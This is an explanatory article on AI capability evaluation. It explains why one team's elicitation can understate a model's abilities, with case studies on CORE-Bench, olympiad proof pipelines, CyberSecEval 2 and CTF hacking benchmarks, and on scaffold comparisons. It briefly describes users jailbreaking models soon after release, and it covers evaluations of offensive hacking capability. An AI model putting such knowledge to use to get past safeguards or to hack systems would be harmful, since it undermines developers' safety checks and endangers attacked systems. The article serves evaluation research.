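# Independent teams and competitions as checks on AI capability elicitation

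## Why one team's test result can understate what a model can do

Capability evaluation measures what an AI model can do by setting it tasks and scoring its answers. AI developers evaluate their own models, and government institutes, specialist companies and academic groups evaluate them too. The voluntary safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie release decisions to the capabilities that evaluations detect, as the evaluation organisation Apollo Research noted in *The Evals Gap* (2024).

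Elicitation is the effort, after training, to get a model's best performance on a task, using prompts, tools, supporting software, repeated attempts or further training. Teams differ in how much of this work they do and how well they do it, so two teams can give the same model the same tasks and report different scores. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, uses the word a little more loosely, to mean bringing out abilities only to the level the testers' question requires. When the question is whether a model could do something dangerous, that level is usually the highest anyone could reach.

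### Three explanations for a failure

When a team reports that a model failed a task, the model may lack the ability, the team may have failed to bring it out, or the test may be faulty because the grader rejected a good answer or the instructions made one impossible. The reported score is the same in each case. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends two questions that biologists ask of a laboratory paper: what did the experimenters measure, and what claims does that support? Here the team measured one model in one set-up. That the model cannot do the task is a much larger claim, and it needs separate evidence that neither the team's methods nor a faulty test caused the failure.

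Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, put the problem into an equation. They write the score on question *i* as

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

where θᵢ is the model's true performance on the question, s(xᵢ) the effect of the particular wording, r(h) the effect of settings such as the randomness of the output, g(c) the effect of surrounding context such as standing instructions, and εᵢ random error. Repeating the test averages out only the last term. The wording, settings and context stay as the tester chose them, and so does whatever bias they bring. Jo and Wilson measured the wording term by rephrasing questions for seven small open models on eight tasks. In 38 of the 56 combinations the original wording gave a systematically different score, by up to 15 percentage points and in either direction. A team that reruns its own test a hundred times therefore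 gets a very precise figure for its own set-up, while a second team that makes its own choices can expose the bias.

Faulty tests are another major reason a result can understate what a model can do. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined the records of 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, a simulation of airline customer service. They found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks: the expected answer broke the airline's stated policy in nine, the instructions were ambiguous in eight, and the database or the grading was wrong in eight. When they dropped those tasks, the average share of tasks that a model passed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that models scored below 2% on the faulty half. That score is so low partly because the search for faults began with tasks that almost no model passed. Kirgis and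 colleagues call the difference under-elicitation, but it belongs with the third explanation, because a better prompt would probably not have helped a model pass a task whose expected answer was wrong. A team at Amazon had separately checked the same 50 tasks and flagged 24, of which 20 were also on the first team's list, so the two teams disagreed about whether nine of the tasks were fair.

The pattern of failures can help distinguish the explanations. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), a set of electrical engineering tasks, treats varied failures as information about the systems tested and identical failures as a reason to suspect the task. One unanimous failure led its developers to an off-by-one error in the grading code, which expected a sensor to register a fault current that would never reach it. They add that a unanimous failure can also come from a blind spot the systems share,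 so someone still has to check the task. The same caution applies when every team of testers fails.

### What elicitation adds, on an invented task

Capture-the-flag contests (CTFs) are hacking contests in which each challenge hides a secret string, the flag, which entrants produce to prove they solved it. In an easy challenge, the author might compress a short text containing the flag, then scramble the result with one of 256 possible keys.

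A tester pastes the scrambled characters into a chat window and asks the model for the flag. The model has to do hundreds of small calculations in text, makes a mistake along the way, and returns nonsense, so it scores zero on this bare prompt.

Next the tester gives the model a Python interpreter. The model writes a program that tries all 256 keys, but no output looks like English because the decrypted text is still compressed. If the test allows only one program and one answer, the score is still zero.

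The tester then builds a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. (Many people also call this a harness, but Kirgis and colleagues use that word only for the infrastructure that hosts and grades the test.) A model with a scaffold that lets it act over many steps is called an agent. The scaffold returns the program's output to the model, which can notice that one of the 256 results starts like a compressed file and unpack it. Suppose this works in one run out of five, and in the other four the agent pursues a wrong idea.

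Repeated attempts also make success more likely. If each run succeeds with probability 0.2, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. But the tester needs a way to pick the right answer from the ten. This is easy in a capture-the-flag challenge, because the flag has a recognisable format. For an essay or a medical diagnosis, picking the right answer may be harder than the task itself, and ten attempts may gain the tester very little.

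The last method is fine-tuning, which is additional training on examples of the kind of work being tested. If many of the failed runs ended when the agent met an error message and stopped to ask the user what to do, training it on a few hundred examples of puzzles carried through to the end might remove the habit. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it is debatable whether the result is still the same model. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, counts it as the same model if a thief or an employee could get access to the original and fine-tune it in the same way.

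The model's result rose from zero to 89% before that last step, without any change to the model itself. Real differences can be similarly large. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on a standard set of software repair tasks with little elicitation and 62.2% with much more.

Under-elicitation happens when testers fail to bring out an ability the model has, which lowers its test result. If three teams get 40%, 55% and 60% from one model on the same tasks, the spread between the highest and lowest scores is 20 points, and the lowest-scoring team under-elicited by at least that much. Headroom is the difference between the best score so far, here 60%, and the best the same model could reach with better elicitation. It might be 2 points or 30. Unlike the spread, it can't be observed, and statistical estimates of it depend on assumptions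 about how the teams' methods relate to one another.

Teams can also get similar results because the test is too easy. A test is saturated when top entrants score near the maximum, so that it no longer separates them. METR (2026) described early signs of saturation in its measurements of time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which an AI succeeds half the time. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Too few of the tasks were hard enough to estimate the upper end precisely. A saturated test can't distinguish between teams that all score 98%, even if they elicited very different levels of capability.

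### How a team checks its own work

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wrote for its researchers. The researchers first set a baseline, so they can attribute a gain to a particular technique, and run a small pilot study before the full experiment. They find and fix egregious failures, check that the agent uses its tools properly, and work through the known prompting techniques. They also report what did not work, which saves colleagues from repeating it and leaves a record of what the team tried. UK AISI treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as norms that are still changing.

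Elicitation can also push a score too high. A team that adjusts its prompts against the same tasks it will report on may end up with prompts that suit only those tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and recommends the three-way split in UK AISI's protocol. The protocol uses two to five tasks for open-ended exploration and, as a rule of thumb, 70–80% for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the reported score. Testers do not look at the tasks in this last group beforehand.

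In March 2024 METR published guidelines on how testers should handle each failure. The team first works on a development set of tasks, reads the transcripts and sorts the failures. A spurious failure has little to do with underlying ability, and a small fix removes it on practically any task. For example, a bug may have cut off the instructions, the model may have refused, or the agent may have submitted its answer unchecked with most of its budget unused. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. METR also recognises trade-offs, where a fix that helps on one task may hurt performance on another. An agent that checks every step may avoid errors on short tasks but run out of budget on long ones.

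The team fixes all the spurious failures and works on the real ones until it has dealt with every major type or, if new types keep appearing, the top five causes. Then it runs the test set. If spurious failures appear there, the team may still correct them by rerunning the task, patching the run and letting it continue, or counting the run as a success. Real failures still count as failures. The team can count a spurious failure as a success because the aim is to estimate what moderate further effort would achieve without doing all the work. That work takes a lot of time. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* reports that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for just two of the models in its time-horizon study.

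The guidelines also list warning signs of poor elicitation, such as low success on easy tasks. Scores that vary widely between runs of the same task, like 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten, may be another sign, though a crash or an ambiguous instruction could also cause this. An outsider can read the transcripts and check that the team has accounted for each remaining failure.

The weak point in METR's scheme is the category of real failures. A failure is real if it has no obvious fix, but what is obvious depends on the evaluator. METR accepts that a real failure may come from a crude scaffold, when a better one would take a lot of work to build or even identify. The category therefore doesn't separate abilities the model lacks from abilities the team failed to elicit, which is the distinction an evaluation needs. METR presented the whole scheme as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and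 had not yet carried out a full evaluation with it.

### What a single team cannot see

A team can find bugs, model refusals and overfitted prompts in its own tests but still miss a method that none of its members thought of. METR's guidelines ask testers to declare that another team is unlikely to improve significantly on their score, but a footnote acknowledges that another team might try a hundred strategies and find one that brings large gains within a week. The testers declare only that they know of no approach that would predictably do so. METR suggests checking the declaration afterwards by having another team try to improve the score.

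Apollo Research argued that testers have no principled way to quantify "how hard we tried" and no way to put an upper bound on a model's capabilities. It compared this problem with jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Developers search for jailbreaks before release and presumably conclude that the model is hard to break, but users almost always break it within hours or days because there are many of them and they try things the developer did not. Apollo's term "evals gap" means that the quality and quantity of evaluations needed for rigorous safety claims could outpace those available. Poor elicitation is one of several reasons for that gap, but some later papers, including *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), use the term for the elicitation problem alone.

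Readers of published results are usually less able than the testers to judge whether a model could have done better. Gringras and Salahshoor audited academic papers that test language models and found that, of the full-text articles on reasoning models, only 21.2% disclosed whether the model's step-by-step reasoning was on or off. Without such a basic setting, a reader cannot tell how hard the authors tried to bring out the model's abilities. Careful authors label their scores as minimums. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) used one deliberately simple scaffold and presents its results as a conservative lower bound, which doesn't show how much higher the model could score.

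### Five kinds of comparison

Outside evidence has to come from somebody who works differently. Five kinds of comparison supply it.

| Comparison | What stays constant | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| A later team retries a task on which an earlier team reported failure, as has happened with hacking benchmarks | Model and tasks | The team, and any techniques that appeared in the meantime |
| One tester runs the same model in several scaffolds | Model, tasks, grading and tester | The scaffold |
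| Teams compete for a prize | Tasks, rules and deadline | Teams, methods and effort, and often the choice of model |
| An external tester, meaning an organisation other than the developer, repeats the developer's test | Model and test | The tester, with its own access, time and incentives |
| Teams search for an ability that the experimenters know is there | The model and its hidden ability | Teams and search methods |

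Companies that host a model may run it with less memory for long texts or at lower numerical precision, so two teams testing "the same model" can end up testing slightly different versions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises testers to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any substantial discrepancy. Without that check, testers may mistake the effects of hosting for a difference in skill between teams.

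If a second team gets a higher score even once, without cheating or a grading error, the first team's score understated what the model can do. If the second team does no better, the model may lack the ability, or both teams may have overlooked the same method. Experimenters know how much ability there was to find only when they hid it themselves.

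## When a later team gets more from the same model

In late November 2025, a team at Princeton published a score of 42% for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. Within about a week, Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, told the team that the same model did far better in a different scaffold. After three days of checking, the team announced on 3 December, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, that the model scored 78% in that scaffold, or 95% after they corrected grading errors. METR's guidelines had already allowed that another team might find large gains like these within a week.

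### CORE-Bench Hard

The Princeton team runs the test as part of its Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The agent receives a paper's code, installs the required libraries, runs the code and answers questions about the output. The team built a standard scaffold, CORE-Agent, and ran different models in it to compare them. Carlini used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent for its own models.

The model solved 19 of 45 tasks (42%) with CORE-Agent and 35 of 45 (78%) with Claude Code. The team then removed one impossible task and accepted answers that the automatic grader had wrongly rejected, which raised the score to 42 of 44 (95%). The change of scaffold therefore accounted for 36 of the 53 percentage points gained, and the grading corrections for the other 17.

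Only the 36-point difference compares scores graded the same way. The public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives a corrected score only for the Claude Code run, and the same grading errors may have marked correct answers wrong in the CORE-Agent run. Under fair grading, the scaffold added about 52 points if the CORE-Agent run lost no correct answers this way, and about 34 if it lost all eight of the answers in question. Extra spending doesn't explain the difference, because the Claude Code run cost $87 and the CORE-Agent run cost at least $153.

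The grading errors had gone unnoticed because the best agents scored around 20% when the team built the test, and few of them got far enough for the errors to matter. The team had run each paper's code three times by hand and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval of the results. When the three runs gave identical numbers, the interval had no width, so the grader rejected answers that differed only by a tiny rounding error. Other questions were vague enough to have more than one right answer.

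Carlini also ran three older Claude models in Claude Code. The leaderboard lists a single run for each.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.1 solved four more tasks in the old scaffold, CORE-Agent, than in Claude Code. That difference could easily be chance, but the 16 tasks that Opus 4.5 gained in Claude Code could not. Switching scaffolds also reversed the models' ranking. Opus 4.5 won by a wide margin in Claude Code but lost to Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent, so a reader of the original leaderboard could have concluded that Anthropic's models had got worse at this work.

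The Princeton team isn't sure why the gap was so large for Opus 4.5. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one. Running Opus 4.5 in a third scaffold, from another developer and with few instructions, would help decide between these explanations.

Carlini was an employee of Anthropic, which makes both the model and Claude Code. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) announced a move there from Google DeepMind in March 2025, initially for a year, and Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, still placed Carlini at the company the following February. The Princeton announcement does not mention this. Carlini was independent of the testers, which was enough to expose what they had missed, but not of the developer, which gains from a high score and knows how it trained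 the model. The Princeton team reproduced the score and offers the code for download, so the result doesn't depend on Carlini's report alone. Carlini's tie to the developer does make the case weaker evidence that an ordinary outside team would have found the same gain, although anyone with access to Claude Code could have tried it.

If developers do train models to suit their own scaffolds, outside testers who put every model in one neutral scaffold will keep understating each developer's models' capabilities by a different, unknown amount. The Princeton team had assumed that models and scaffolds were too loosely coupled for this to matter. After the re-test, it began to look for scaffolds that suit particular models.

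### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets school students six problems, each worth seven points, and asks for full written proofs. MathArena, a project that tests models on competitions too recent to be in their training data, ran leading models on the 2025 problems. *MathArena* (2025) reports that none reached 40%, with GPT-5 scoring 38.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 31.6% and Grok-4 21.4%.

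Huang and Yang (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, got five complete solutions out of six from Gemini 2.5 Pro within the same month, and later from the other two models as well. Five of six is 83.3%. (The paper puts its accuracy at about 85.7%, which does not match its own count.) They did no further training. They built a pipeline that makes a model check and repair its own proofs:

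1. The model writes several first attempts, under a prompt that asks for rigour and tells it to admit when a proof is incomplete.
2. It reviews and improves each attempt.
3. The same model, now prompted as a strict examiner, lists critical errors and gaps in the justification.
4. It reviews that list, to weed out false complaints, and then corrects the proof.
5. The checking and correcting repeat until the proof passes the examiner five times running, or until the pipeline gives up on it.

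Huang and Yang attribute the gain partly to the extra reasoning the pipeline allowed. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 tokens (fragments of words) to reason before it answered, and on these problems it nearly always used them all. Each further step in the pipeline gave it up to 32,768 more.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains that MathArena took four answers to each problem, each the winner of a knockout tournament among 32 candidates, with the model itself as judge. That makes 128 candidate proofs per problem. Huang and Yang give a number only for the third problem, where they started from 20 attempts and revised them repeatedly. Nobody matched the amount of computing the two teams used, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from better organisation and how much from extra computing. There is good reason to expect that organisation contributed,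 because revision can fix a nearly correct proof even when all 32 candidates contain a mistake, so that choosing the best one wouldn't help.

Another weakness of the paper's first version was that its prompts suggested induction for Problem 1 and analytic geometry for Problem 2. Huang and Yang argued that a larger system would have tried these standard methods anyway. That may be true, but a person who knows which standard method works has already done part of the job. Huang and Yang later removed the two hints, left the code unchanged, and still got correct proofs of both problems, using more compute. The solutions from Grok-4 and GPT-5 used no hints.

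MathArena then made a cleaner comparison by running the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students. The model scored 57.7% on its own, equivalent to 92nd place among 434 human contestants, and 94.5% in the pipeline, equivalent to 3rd place. MathArena produced both scores, and the competition took place after Huang and Yang had released the code, so they could not have fitted the pipeline to the problems.

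All three models failed Problem 6 of the Olympiad even with the pipeline. The experimental systems from Google and OpenAI that reached gold-medal standard that summer solved the same five problems and also failed Problem 6. Epoch AI attributes this agreement to a gap in difficulty between the problems. On a scale kept by the coach of the United States team, the five solved problems rate between 5 and 25, and Problem 6 rates 50. Systems of quite different strength would all have solved the same five, so the matching results don't show that everyone had reached the limit of what the models could do.

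A year later, the pipeline was no longer necessary for a top score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports 42 points out of 42 on the 2026 Olympiad, with no scaffold and no tools. The model wrote four independent solutions to each problem, and a panel of three AI judges accepted all 24. Human experts graded one solution per problem and gave each full marks. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026) also reports perfect scores for models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu. Opus 5 had an output limit of 256,000 tokens, about eight times the reasoning allowance that had limited Gemini 2.5 Pro. The problems were different, so the two years' scores are not strictly comparable. Still, the 2025 pipeline, unlike MathArena's baseline, gave an early view of a level that later models reached unaided.

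### Two earlier cases from hacking tests

People who argue that evaluations understate AI capabilities often cite two results from 2024. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) summarizes both. Google's Project Naptime raised scores on Meta's CyberSecEval 2 from 5% to 100% and from 24% to 76%, and five weeks of work raised the score on InterCode-CTF from 40% to 92%. In most of these comparisons, the gain attributable to elicitation is smaller than the reported increase.

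In *CyberSecEval 2*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) gave models short programs with a deliberate flaw and asked for an input that would exploit it. They concluded that current models were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence in this field. Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, objected that the test was unrealistically hard. The model saw a whole source file and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Their framework, in development since mid-2023, gave the model a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and up to 16 steps per attempt.

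GPT-4 Turbo scored 5% in Meta's tests on buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. When Glazunov and Brand repeated Meta's procedure with the same model, they got 2%. In their Naptime framework, the model scored 71% with a single attempt and 100% with ten.

The rise from 24% to 76%, on a harder group of memory errors, reflects several factors. GPT-4 Turbo had scored 16% in Meta's paper, so the 24% must be another model's score. The 76% is GPT-4 Turbo's result with 20 attempts per task. Glazunov and Brand had also modified the test to detect crashes more reliably, which by itself doubled GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score from 16% to 32%. They also found that many of the programs contained an unintended weakness that was much easier to trigger than the intended one. After they removed it, the model scored 32% with Meta's prompt and 55% in Naptime with 20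 attempts per task. With one attempt, it scored 26% with Meta's prompt and 32% in Naptime.

Their retry also under-elicited a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. They had kept Meta's wording, which didn't include an instruction to look for a vulnerability. When they added one sentence with that instruction, the model's buffer-overflow score with 20 attempts rose 46 points, from 26% to 72%.

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 capture-the-flag challenges at high-school level. GPT-4 solved 40 of them in the original 2023 paper. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, a study from the nonprofit Palisade Research, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) reached 95% using GPT-4o with o1-preview for planning, and 92% with GPT-4o alone. They left out 15 tasks they judged unsolvable in their set-up, most of which needed web pages that no longer existed. Petrov and Volkov mistakenly credit the original 40% to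 GPT-4o, which makes the comparison look as if it used one model throughout.

Turtayev and colleagues ran GPT-4o in a scaffold based on the original design, and it solved 30% of the 85 remaining tasks in one attempt and 50% in ten. In their own scaffold, it solved 92% in five attempts. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 in the original design, so comparing the new GPT-4o result with the earlier GPT-4 result understates the gain from elicitation.

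The improvement came from simple changes. The team let the agent see its full history, gave it 30 turns instead of ten, installed software it had tried to use, made it reason before each command and had it write a plan partway through. When they undid these changes one at a time, the agent solved between two and eight fewer tasks than the 81 it had solved with all of them. The first testers had missed several small improvements, and checking for any one of them would not have revealed the full shortfall.

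### How much of the gain was elicitation

Each of the five headline gains can be checked against the fairest comparison that the same sources allow, which uses one model on both sides and keeps the grading and number of attempts as similar as possible.

| Test | Headline | Fairest comparison | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 42% to 95% | Opus 4.5, one run each, original grading: 42% to 78% | 36 |
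| Mathematics contests | 31.6% to 83.3% | Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 university contest, both scores from MathArena: 57.7% to 94.5% | 37 |
| CyberSecEval 2, buffer overflow | 5% to 100% | GPT-4 Turbo, one attempt: 2% to 71% | 69 |
| CyberSecEval 2, memory corruption | 24% to 76% | GPT-4 Turbo, 20 attempts, weakness removed: 32% to 55% | 23 |
| InterCode-CTF | 40% to 92% | GPT-4o, ten attempts in the old design and five in the new: 50% to 92% | 42 |

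The fair gains are all smaller than the headline gains, which are 95 points for the buffer overflows and between 52 and 53 points for the rest. But the fair gains are still large, since in each case a competent team had published a score at least 23 points below what the same model could do.

Extra attempts are a fair part of elicitation when the question is what a determined user could achieve, especially where a flag or a crash proves success. They only mislead when the earlier team had one attempt and the reader attributes the difference to skill. Using a newer model is a more serious problem, because a higher score then doesn't establish what the old model could do. The research institute RAND also used newer models than the original when it re-tested a hacking contest, so the same limit applies to any higher scores it found.

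Knowledge of the test is harder to correct for. Palisade spent several weeks improving its agent on the same 85 tasks it reported results for, without holding back a separate group, so some of the gain may not carry over to other challenges. UK AISI's protocol exists to prevent this practice. Turtayev and colleagues also suspect that part of the test was in the model's training data. When they told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right, and agents sometimes answered one task with the flag from another. But GPT-4o had the same training data when it solved half the tasks in the old scaffold, so memorised flags are unlikely to explain most of the rise to 92%.

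The mathematics pipeline passed a stricter check when MathArena tried it on a contest held after Huang and Yang wrote the code. CORE-Bench's designers made a similar check possible by holding back a second set of papers for use once an agent passed 80%. They opened that set after the re-test.

### Why these cases don't give the usual shortfall

The five fair gains average about 41 points. Adding that to the next published score would be a mistake, since these retries became known because they succeeded. Teams have little reason to announce a two-point gain after five weeks of work, and even less reason to announce a lower score.

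Suppose 100 teams retry published tests. Ten gain 40 points and the other 90 gain two, so the average gain is 5.8 points. If all ten successful teams publish but only one in ten of the rest do, readers see 19 results with an average gain of 22 points, nearly four times the true figure. Nobody knows the real proportions for AI evaluations, so nobody can calculate a correction for the bias.

Small gains and failures are published when they accompany a success. The decline of Opus 4.1 in Claude Code is public because Opus 4.5 did so well there. Turtayev and colleagues report that a more elaborate method, which explores several lines of attack in parallel, did no better than their simpler agent. Other results are never published. Glazunov and Brand tried to run models from the French company Mistral in Naptime, but left out the scores because they could not get the multi-step set-up to work reliably.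 The omission was sensible, but it leaves the published record without a score for an unsuccessful retry.

Teams also choose which evaluations to retry. Glazunov and Brand picked a test whose format they already thought unreasonable, and a second team should expect its largest gains on a test with an obvious handicap. If the first team had already tried tools, long runs and several prompts, its evaluation would be a less attractive target and would probably understate the model's ability by less.

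To estimate the usual shortfall, researchers would need to choose retries without regard to how likely they are to succeed, for example by randomly sampling published evaluations, and report every result. None of the cases here comes from such a sample. A tester can avoid part of the problem by deciding in advance which scaffolds to compare and publishing all the scores, as METR did when it compared scaffolds on its own tasks.

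## When one tester runs the same model in several scaffolds

To measure how much the scaffold matters, a laboratory can change only the scaffold and keep the model, tasks, token budget and grading the same. This isolates the scaffold's effect better than most retries by a second team do. But one team still picks the scaffolds, connects them to its tasks and sets the budget, so its mistakes and blind spots can affect every score.

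### Claude Code and Codex on time-horizon tasks

METR makes most of its time-horizon measurements in two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. Some readers doubted the results because Anthropic and OpenAI have put so much work into their own coding scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026 a METR researcher tested whether Claude Code and Codex would do better.

ReAct is a loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and takes the next one. Triframe calls the model several times for each action. One call suggests a strategy, parallel calls propose actions, further calls rate the proposals, and only the best-rated action runs. Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code is also a loop, but its main agent can start subagents to search code or plan. Codex and Claude Code have much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds,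 and each company has optimised its product for its own models.

The researcher ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, then compared the results with earlier ones from METR's two scaffolds, ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. In preliminary measurements, each model had done better in that scaffold than in METR's other one. The token limit per attempt was the same in the new runs as in the earlier ones, 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5.

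A bootstrap shows how much a result depends on which tasks were in the test. The tester repeatedly draws a random sample from the original tasks, allowing repeats, and recalculates both time horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, about what chance would give. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so the evidence favors Triframe but isn't statistically significant. These percentages don't put a limit on how large the true difference could be, and METR concludes only that it probably isn't huge.

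The researcher worried that Claude Code might need more tokens than ReAct, because its score was still rising near the token limit. Raising the limit fourfold, to 32 million tokens, barely changed the time horizon. The researcher also read transcripts of tasks on which the products did much worse than METR's scaffolds, and found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. Those runs were rescored.

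METR acknowledges that its set-up of the two products was rough, and that a prompt telling the agents not to give up early might have helped moderately. People mostly use both products while checking in on the agent, but nobody does so during these tests. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes finished its plan, identified the solution as poor and submitted it anyway. The GPT-5-Codex model might also have used Codex better than GPT-5 did, though the researcher doubted that it would more than double the time horizon.

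An earlier METR test covered GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model specialised for Codex. In November 2025 METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own scaffold and less than an hour in Codex. The two sets of tasks were not identical, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but METR's results showed no sign that its scaffold was limiting the model's performance.

Choosing a scaffold is now a routine step in these measurements. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR uses a small development set to choose among ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code, Codex and others, then runs the model six times on each task in a separate test set. Using separate tasks keeps a scaffold that did well on the development set by luck from inflating the reported score.

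### Large gaps on a public leaderboard

Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which includes CORE-Bench, gives a very different impression. It typically runs a model in one general scaffold and in another designed for the benchmark. *Just a Wrapper?*, by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, analysed the leaderboard's scores and costs for 18 models on eight benchmarks. In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by about 100 times. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that AI progress normally cuts prices about tenfold a year, so a change that large equals roughly two years of progress.

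On ScienceAgentBench, a specialised scaffold made models consistently cheaper to run and more accurate, but on GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and file reading, the specialised scaffold improved some models and harmed others. When the scaffold changed on GAIA, any two models had only about a 58% chance of keeping their order, compared with 50% if the rankings were unrelated.

Rankings on SciCode, a scientific programming test, stayed mostly the same when the scaffold changed. Gundlach and colleagues report substantial reordering on most of the other benchmarks, although in their appendix they describe most rankings as moderately well preserved. The clearest reversal, between CORE-Agent and Claude Code on CORE-Bench, is based on only four models.

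Their most striking claim is that scaffolds explain more of the variation in results than models do. It comes from a regression of this form:

logit(accuracy) = a + b · log(price) + benchmark effect + (model effect or scaffold effect) + error

The logit of an accuracy *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 94% to 95% counts almost five times as much as one from 50% to 51%. With only price and benchmark included, the regression had an adjusted R² of 0.519, so these two explained about half the variation. Adding an effect for each scaffold raised the adjusted R² more than adding one for each model did.

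The regression favours scaffolds because most of them appear on only one benchmark. The effect of such a scaffold can fit that benchmark closely, while a model's effect has to be the same on every benchmark where the model appears. If a model is good at browsing and bad at programming, its single effect averages the two, and the regression counts the rest as variation that models don't explain. The regression also holds price constant, so a scaffold that reaches the same accuracy at ten times the cost counts as worse. That makes sense for a buyer, but a tester looking for dangerous abilities mostly cares about the highest accuracy anyone can reach.

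A more direct comparison gave the opposite result. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, where scores differed by 4.9 points across five scaffolds running the same model and by 16.8 points across twelve models in the same scaffold.

### How much of a gap is luck

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, ran two Chinese models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Each model's pass rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds, and only that largest gap came close to statistical significance. (The paper's breakdown of failures gives slightly different counts, which would make the gap 10 points.) Token use differed much more. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, OpenCode used 1.1 million tokens per solved task, about 40 times as many as Goose's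 28,000.

Vats and Golev acknowledge that part of that gap may come from how each scaffold counts tokens. They also gave all three scaffolds nearly the same system prompt and the same written advice on how to work. Much of the difference between scaffolds lies in their instructions, so the shared prompt probably brought the pass rates closer together.

An agent's score also varies between identical runs. Liu and Han cite a study in which ten runs of one model in one scaffold differed by up to 6 points on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software repair tasks. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives a model only a command line, and repeated many of the runs unchanged as a control for this variation.

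On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as a simple rerun. Changing the model altered 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36, 37 and 36 tasks in three runs of Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the other 445 tasks, average scores across four models differed by 0.2 points between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent. Opus 5.5 scored 93% to 95% on those tasks in every scaffold, which is close enough to the maximum to hide some differences.

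Liu and Han calculate that a single comparison on 45 tasks would detect a true 13-point difference only about half the time, while 445 tasks would reliably detect a difference of about 5 points. Vats and Golev therefore could not have ruled out a moderate scaffold effect with their 50 tasks.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) also found little benefit from richer tools. It gave agents chains of requests to change the same code. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 and two Chinese models completed no more chains in Codex, OpenHands or a scaffold called pi than in mini-SWE-agent. The completion rate of one of the Chinese models, GLM-5.3-Flash, was 29 points lower in Codex than in mini-SWE-agent.

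### Where large gaps come from

Other experiments from 2026 found much larger effects. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 66 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark in *Finding the Right Fit*. On 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 scored 57% in OpenHands and 30% in pi, while GPT-6 Astra scored 49% in OpenHands and 60% in pi. They ran each combination only once, so some of the difference is noise, but Opus 5 solved 36 tasks in OpenHands and 19 in pi, a far bigger gap than reruns usually produce.

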